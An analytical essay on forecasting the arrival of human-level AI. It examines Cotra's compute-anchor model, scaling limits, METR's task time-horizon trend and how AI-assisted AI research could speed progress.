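Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She reduced that figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative AI that nobody has built. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple gains. For at least two of the anchors,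 Cotra had assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute requirement by only about a hundredfold by 2100. Progress of threefold a year would reach that limit in a little over four years.

A rough calculation shows how the corrections affect the date. Alexander estimates that effective compute had to grow by about twelve factors of ten in Cotra's forecast. Starting in 2020 and growing 3.6-fold a year, it would get there by about 2042. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and moves the date to 2033, and correcting everything gives 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she capped algorithmic progress.

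Alexander's corrected date of 2030 comes from a different model. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI's help with AI research, which moved the median to 2043. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025. Faster growth rates alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from Crox's judgement that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which led him to cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Alexander therefore oversimplifies in attributing the whole error to growth rates, since about half of the correction depends on a judgement about how capable AI already was.

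Cotra's model put the chance of a date as early as today's typical median forecast at less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research called the model overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The blogger nostalgebraist also complained that the results of an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers. He mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep improving at their old pace, and only briefly mentioned algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to matter most.

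### The same sum with current figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in mid-2025. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs during a human upbringing, so the lifetime anchor in its simplest form was too low.

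The other factor is software progress, which includes better training data and algorithms. A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that it cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Multiplying the two central figures gives 50-fold annual growth in effective compute, far above the 12-fold that forecasters commonly used in 2025.

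The table applies the formula to illustrative gaps of different sizes, though Crox's figures imply a gap of a factor of about 200,000 from 2024 systems.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap | Billionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 18.9 years |
| 10-fold (compute 5, software 2) | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 12-fold (compute 4, software 3) | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 8.3 years |
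| 50-fold (compute 5, software 10) | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 250-fold (compute 5, software 50) | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

If human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute of Grok 4, it would arrive in early 2029 if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, in mid-2031 if it grows 10-fold, and in early 2038 if it grows threefold. Closing a millionfold gap within ten years requires average growth of about fourfold a year, and closing a billionfold gap requires about eightfold.

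Software progress, which threw off Cotra's forecast, is still the least certain input. Published estimates collected by Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They rely on a small number of models, often with undisclosed training compute, and mostly leave out the later stages of training in which models learn to reason. The same researcher acknowledges that if one criticism of his earlier work is correct, the true growth rate could be nine times lower than he estimated. He also points out that tenfold growth a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Better data may account for much of the difference.

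The fivefold figure for compute is firmer, but it describes the whole period since 2020. Companies have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025, and according to the newsletter, AI improved over the following year without much growth in training compute. Forecasters who extend both trends from today may therefore be extending a compute trend that has already weakened.

### Whether the growth can last

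Scaling alone could bring about a singularity within ten years only if compute keeps growing fast enough and more compute keeps making AI more capable.

Money is the most obvious limit. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a leading training run grows about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys grows by 49%. Together they produce the fivefold trend. If costs kept growing at that rate and the leading run cost $1 billion in 2026, the leading run would cost about $43 billion in 2029 and $525 billion in 2031. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips would increase compute only about 1.5-fold a year. With twofold software progress, the bottom of the newsletter's range, effective compute would then grow threefold a year, so the slow row of the table is plausible for AI after the investment boom.

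The leading companies have so far grown faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling every year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. The article concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

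Growth in computing power has slowed but not collapsed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in spending on compute at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so for now growth is limited more by production than by weak demand.

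Growth in computing power is getting harder to pay for, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash has to come from savings, lenders, new investors or faster sales growth. The best evidence for faster sales growth is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

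Construction time also limits growth in computing power. Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying them takes about six months. Building a large data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new state-of-the-art chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see a return at each step before they pay for the next. If the trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment in about 2030, but these delays would move the date to about 2035.

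Builders can beat such schedules. xAI finished its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, and since the article appeared, OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year the article assumed. But the plans for the largest sites do point to slower growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the largest one planned for January 2028 would have that of 3.7 million, a doubling about every eleven months. Developers could make up some of the difference by spreading a training run over several sites.

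Companies may need to add chips faster because they cannot keep lengthening training runs. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A company planning a longer run generally does better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

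Electricity supply looks more likely to delay growth in computing power than to cap it. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what the state of New York uses, and developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

Text is scarcer. An older study by Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected that amount to grow only 50% by 2030. Models can partly make up for the shortage by generating their own training material. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and its developers train the next model on the correct solutions. This works well in mathematics and programming, but business strategies are much harder to check.

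*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. It estimates that repeating this decade's growth in compute would then take until about 2050. It also suggests that training models to reason may mostly draw out abilities they already have. Epoch AI found that 6% of the mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. That makes this explanation less likely for mathematics, but the question remains open for work without checkable answers.

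A slowdown could delay the date by years. In the opening illustration, growth of 12-fold a year closed the gap in mid-2032. If growth is 12-fold in 2027 and 2028 and threefold afterwards, the date moves to early 2037. If it falls to twofold after 2028, the date moves to late 2041. Software progress would probably slow along with compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and because some ideas help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Treating compute and software as independent trends therefore makes the forecast seem more reliable than it is.

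Past forecasts of a slowdown were also premature. In the early 2020s, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in compute to slow and urged a shift towards other approaches, but training compute kept growing fivefold a year. The argument for a slowdown is stronger now because AI investment is close to 1% of world output, and that share cannot keep multiplying for long.

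Scaling could still produce human-level AI before these limits take full effect. Epoch's older study estimated that chip production would allow a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, or 200 to 10,000 times the size of Grok 4's. To close a millionfold gap by the end of that year, software improvements would have to contribute the remaining factor of 100 to 5,000. That is about 2.3-fold to 4.7-fold a year, well within the newsletter's range. If the gap is a billionfold, the software gain would have to be a thousand times larger.

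### Is the brain the right comparison?

Yudkowsky has long rejected this kind of forecast. He argues that brains and computers use energy and calculation so differently that one is no useful guide to the other. In an imagined dialogue that Alexander's 2022 review quotes, he told the biological forecasters, "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He expected that two years before the end of the world, somebody would still be publishing an estimate that AGI was thirty years away. He also thought researchers would find a new approach to AI well before 2050, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

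No such approach has replaced the current one, and effective compute has so far been a good guide to what AI can do. Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with correctly concluding that 2050 was too late. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either existing methods would succeed early or people would invent better ones.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, raised a more specific objection. Cotra had assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noted that these comparisons would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later, even though algorithms improved greatly over that time. Even at Cotra's rate of 30% a year,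 twenty years of progress amount to a factor of about 190. This is a serious flaw, because an estimate of how good algorithms are in a given year has to use evidence from that year.

Forecasters can avoid comparisons with the brain by starting, as Crox did, from the share of work that existing AI can do. They then have to estimate how much more compute AI would need to do the rest. Davidson's central estimate was that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take a million times as much compute, and that figure is also largely a judgement.

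The anchors give widely different estimates of the computing power required. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was 10²⁸ FLOP, while the evolution anchor reached 10⁴⁵ in Alexander's account, 10¹⁷ times as much. Alexander replies that the extremes roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result. Fast growth also reduces the effect of errors on the forecast date. At 12-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only eleven months. At threefold growth, the same error moves it by more than two years, and a thousandfold error moves it by more than six. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters most if AI has not arrived before growth slows.

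Current methods might also be insufficient with any realistic amount of compute. Larger training runs might not give an AI some necessary ability, such as learning steadily from months of experience in a job. In that case, the crossing date would mark only the year in which one requirement was met.

### An inherited model

Some critics think that believers in early dates are anchored on an idea they inherited. AI enthusiasts developed the extrapolation from computing power in the 1970s and 1980s. Vinge took up Moravec's figures, and in 1998 members of the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for such ideas, argued about the singularity on the assumption that parity with the brain was the critical threshold. Kurzweil then popularized the idea, which also influenced Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. People who had long expected human-level AI in the 2020s were therefore ready to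 see the AI boom as confirmation.

Almost any AI boom would have seemed to confirm the basic model. The model predicts that AI will matter little when computers are far weaker than brains and enormously when they are far stronger, but it predicts nothing definite about the years in between. Fast growth in AI revenue therefore fits the model, but slow growth would too. Belief in a coming singularity may also help produce its own evidence. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, put a large sum into OpenAI partly because of an interest in the singularity, and such investments pay for the chips that keep the trend going.

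However, the origin of an idea doesn't make it false. Moravec named the 2020s when AI had achieved little, and machines that can converse, write software and prove theorems appeared at about the time computers reached his estimate of the brain's power. This is one success, from a method whose other inputs were rough, but a forecaster with no model would have had little reason to pick that decade.

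Pressure can also make forecasts later. One reader of Alexander's retrospective suspected that Cotra's 2050s date partly reflected what sounded respectable in 2020, and that she would have adjusted another input if her figure for algorithmic progress had led to a much earlier year. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had used the only suitable study available and had been open about its weakness.

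## From the length of tasks AI can finish to a date

A forecaster can extend a trend in what AI can already do instead of estimating how much computing human-level AI needs. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. To get a date, the forecaster picks a horizon long enough to matter, counts how many doublings away it is, and multiplies by the time each doubling takes.

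### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast. A computer scores the answers.

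METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR had no human times, its researchers estimated the length. Each AI then attempts each task several times without help, and METR records how often it succeeds.

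Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To each AI's results METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

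METR also reports the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter has a *β* of about 0.86. It would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, half of those that take 16 hours, and 20% of those that take 80 hours. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the AI would complete 99% of those that take about five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

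METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long an AI takes to do them. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

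The people METR times are also new to each task. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A 16-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced insider one to three hours.

### The trend since 2019

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR measured in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over the whole period. They noticed that o3 lay above the trend line and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024.

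In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new estimates showed faster growth in the length of tasks AI can finish.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
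| January 2026 revision | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | – |

Part of the speed-up came from changing the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

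In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements again on 20 November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the same account. If o3's 110 minutes had doubled every seven months, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been about 12 hours, less than a third of a 40-hour week.

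In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked for flaws in the chart by reanalysing how 26 AIs performed on the 228 tasks. They found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

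By METR's revised figures, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Some of the fast growth between them was therefore on the easier part of the scale. But the horizon has since grown about fortyfold, from an hour to a working week, doubling roughly every four months on the harder part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

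The human times are another weak point, since METR treats them as exact. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed lengths in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move a forecast date by only about four months.

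ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might matter more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

### From doublings to a date

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, the wait for a longer horizon *X* is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*X*/*H*)

This illustration starts with a task length of 16 hours at the end of 2026. That was the highest measurement METR trusted on its earlier tasks, so it is lower than the latest reported figure. A work-year is about 2,000 hours.

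| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 4.3 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 25 months | 30 months | 49 months |
| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 37 months | 44 months | 72 months |
| A hundred work-years | 13.6 | 49 months | 59 months | 95 months |

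At the fast pace, the horizon would reach a work-year in January 2029 and a hundred work-years in January 2031. At the slow pace, it would reach them in January 2031 and November 2034. Starting from a working week instead of 16 hours makes every date earlier, by about five months at the fast pace and nine at the slow one.

Within ten years, AI could finish tasks that take a hundred work-years only if the length of tasks it can finish doubles in less than about 8.8 months on average. Every doubling time METR has published is shorter than that, and even the slow end of the 2025 paper's interval is 7.9 months. Growth could therefore be a good deal slower and still reach a hundred work-years in time, provided that the trend continues at all.

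Someone who wants an AI to succeed more than half the time has to wait longer. Ord observed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI reaches 80% success on a task about two doublings after it reaches 50%. Two doublings took 14 months at the old pace and take about seven at the new one.

Kwa and colleagues similarly extrapolated to a horizon of one work-month. Their central date was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The table's fast column gives the end of 2027, so progress is still on course for the earlier date. They warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether their tasks resemble real work and whether the trend will change, neither of which the calculation covers.

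### Which horizon would count as AGI?

The arithmetic gives a date for any task length, but the forecaster has to decide which length matters. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because of the AI researcher Richard Ngo's idea of a "1-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. Ngo reasoned that such an AI would have to be better than people at founding companies, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to learn enough about the job to be useful.

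METR's one-month horizon is much narrower than Ngo's 1-month AGI, and Kwa and colleagues say the two aren't the same. An AI with that horizon would succeed half the time on well-specified software tasks that take people a month.

Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours for software.

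A skill 40 to 100 times behind software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, it lags by 19 to 24 months at the fast pace and by 37 to 46 months at the slow one. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so equal rates are a reasonable but uncertain assumption. A milestone that covers most intellectual work depends heavily on these lagging skills, so the date for software will be too early for it.

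Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. If an AI were at least as good as people at projects of every length, its success rate might never fall to 50%, so no task length would mark its horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the forecaster has to pick a finite horizon as a stand-in for AGI or assume that the horizon will at some point depart from the trend. METR tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity, to the data up to March 2025, but found that the exponential fitted much better.

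Superintelligence fits the scale even less well. METR measures tasks in human working time, so a problem that no person could solve has no length on its scale. Even a hundred work-years is hard to interpret, because no expert can spend a hundred years on a task. METR also counts only work that people cannot easily divide. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can be one long task because each repair exposes the next fault. A project that occupies twenty engineers for five years might qualify as a hundred work-years if its parts depended closely on one another. An AI that completed half of such projects would match a good team, but it would not greatly exceed the best humans, as a superintelligence would.

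The hundred work-years in the table is a guess at the task length at which AI might replace whole research teams. METR's data gives no reason to choose it over ten or a thousand. Moving from ten to a thousand delays the forecast date by two years at the fast pace and nearly four at the slow one, which is more than most disputes about the measurements would change it. Whichever length the forecaster picks, the resulting date is for the AI, and the forecaster must still add the delay before any effect on economic growth.

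### When the test becomes too easy

To find where an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI fails. A test with too few such tasks left is saturated. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By February, METR (2026) was calling the collection "nearly saturated".

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. The January revision had given the previous model, Opus 4.5, a horizon of 5.3 hours with a narrower interval, from 2.8 to 12 hours.

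Small choices in the analysis also began to matter. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from this and other evidence that the model was roughly on trend.

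A saturated test can make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. An ordinary test score levels off near 100%, so AI seems to have stopped improving. A time horizon can shoot upwards instead. If an AI solved every task in the collection, no finite horizon would fit its results best, and only the limits that METR's statistical method puts on extreme values would keep the estimate finite. Someone who saw that chart might think an intelligence explosion had begun, when the AI had improved by only the usual amount and the collection had no tasks hard enough for it to fail.

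METR repaired its chart by adding longer tasks, and the time horizons then followed an exponential trend again. This kind of chart-breaking is unrelated to a singularity, because if world output doubled in a year, better statistics would not bring growth back within the range of the industrial era.

Repairs will get harder, though. To time one person on a work-year task, METR would have to pay an expert for a year, and at the present pace the best horizon would grow tenfold before the expert finished. As the chart extends to longer tasks, it will therefore depend more on people's estimates of how long the tasks would take them. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the task lengths in the January collection already came from an expert's estimate because METR lacked enough valid human times.

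### Checkable work and work that needs judgment

METR's original tasks all had answers that a computer could check, which may have made the models look more capable than they are. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models on attempts that can be scored. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a new research direction, because its value may take years to become clear.

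The November update included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

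However, the models are improving at designing tests. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" at this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs were useful, though the bar may be lower than what a professional test designer would want to use. Designing a good test of AI takes the kind of judgment that AI research requires, and METR's staff are unusually well placed to recognise a good test.

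METR had seen signs of this weakness before. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. On a separate open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than another recent Claude model on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

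Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the difference by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

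A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if horizons for real work grow as fast as METR's, the gap delays every date in the table by 18 months at the fast pace and 35 months at the slow one. Reaching tasks of a hundred work-years would then take 18.6 doublings, which fit into ten years if each takes less than 6.4 months. Part of the gap may also come from extrapolation, because Naam inferred METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability.

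Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is more damaging to short timelines than the first finding because, if it continues, the gap will widen every month and the delay will keep growing. But four months is a short time from which to judge a growth rate, and some evidence points the other way. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones, and Opus 5.5's rating suggests that judgment also improved visibly over a year.

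The disagreement will be hard to settle with data. A time horizon is a length of time, so researchers can measure whether it has doubled, but they can't do that with a rating like "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to date AGI is therefore assuming that judgment improves about as fast as programming ability.

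### The S-curve objection

Exponential growth in the real world always ends. It commonly turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Critics object that METR's chart may show only the early part of such a curve.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. Small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. An invented example shows how small the early slowdown is. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, doubles every 3.6 months, and will level off at 2,000 hours. In the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 16 hours the horizon has reached 0.8% of its ceiling, so it grows 0.8% more slowly than a true exponential would. If the ceiling were 200,000 hours, growth would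 be 0.008% slower.

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% in each direction, so nobody could tell the two cases apart today. Even with the lower ceiling, growth would not be 20% slower until the horizon reached 400 hours, about 18 months later. But AI would never quite be able to finish tasks that take a person a work-year under the lower ceiling, while under the higher one it would reach that point almost on schedule and go on to longer tasks.

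The reply explains why METR does not draw a bend on its chart, but it gives no reason to think the bend is far away. The chart would show "no slowdown so far" whether the bend was near or far. A forecaster has to look for evidence about the bend in whatever has been driving the growth.

Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute could slow the trend and that better training for long tasks could speed it up. AI that does AI research could also speed it up, a possibility METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The effect of compute limits is easier to predict, since most of METR's data come from years when training compute grew faster than it probably can for much longer.

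Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a work-year after 28 months instead of 25, because nearly all the necessary doublings would happen before the slowdown. It would reach a hundred work-years after 121 months instead of 49, just outside the ten-year limit.

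## How far AI that speeds up AI research moves the date

AI that helps with AI research could offset slower growth in computing power or bring the date forward. The size of the effect depends on how much the AI helps and whether that help increases over time.

Suppose a milestone is eight years away at today's pace. If AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast from now on, the milestone arrives in 8/1.3, or about 6.2 years. If progress is twice as fast, it arrives in four years. A gradual speed-up can lead to the same date. If progress starts at today's pace and speeds up each year by half of today's pace, then in *t* years the field makes as much progress as it would in *t* + *t*²/4 years at today's pace. That equals eight when *t* is four, and by then progress is three times as fast as today.

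| Pace of progress | Milestone 4 years away | Milestone 8 years away | Milestone 15 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| Constant 1.3-fold speed-up | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 11.5 years |
| Constant twofold speed-up | 2 years | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| Today's pace, rising by half of it every year | 2.5 years | 4 years | 6 years |

A forecaster who thinks AGI is eight years away at today's pace can predict it within a decade without assuming that AI speeds up AI research. One who thinks it is 15 years away needs to assume only a small speedup. If the pace rose each year by a tenth of today's level, 15 years of progress would fit into ten.

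"Today's pace" may already include AI's help. If AI is part of the reason that time horizons now double in under four months, a forecaster who extends that trend has counted AI's current contribution and should add only any further speedup. Faster AI research also shortens only the wait for the AI itself, not the delay after it arrives.

### When feedback becomes explosive

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if a company's AI could do all of its AI research but the company never got another chip. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these would improve the software further. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

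Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research, which are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the returns are exactly one, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns are above one, and more time if they are below one, even though AI does all the work.

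In this illustration, the first doubling takes six months and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| Returns to software research | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Returns of 0.7 and 1.2 would be hard to tell apart in the first year, but the wait would be 27 years with the first and three years with the second. In either case, research would at first go much faster than it does now, because a company could run many more AI researchers than it has employees.

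Ord reaches the same threshold by another route in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most one, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, *L* equals the number of chips times *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential if that exponent exceeds one, which happens when the returns to software research, *λ*/*β*, exceed one.

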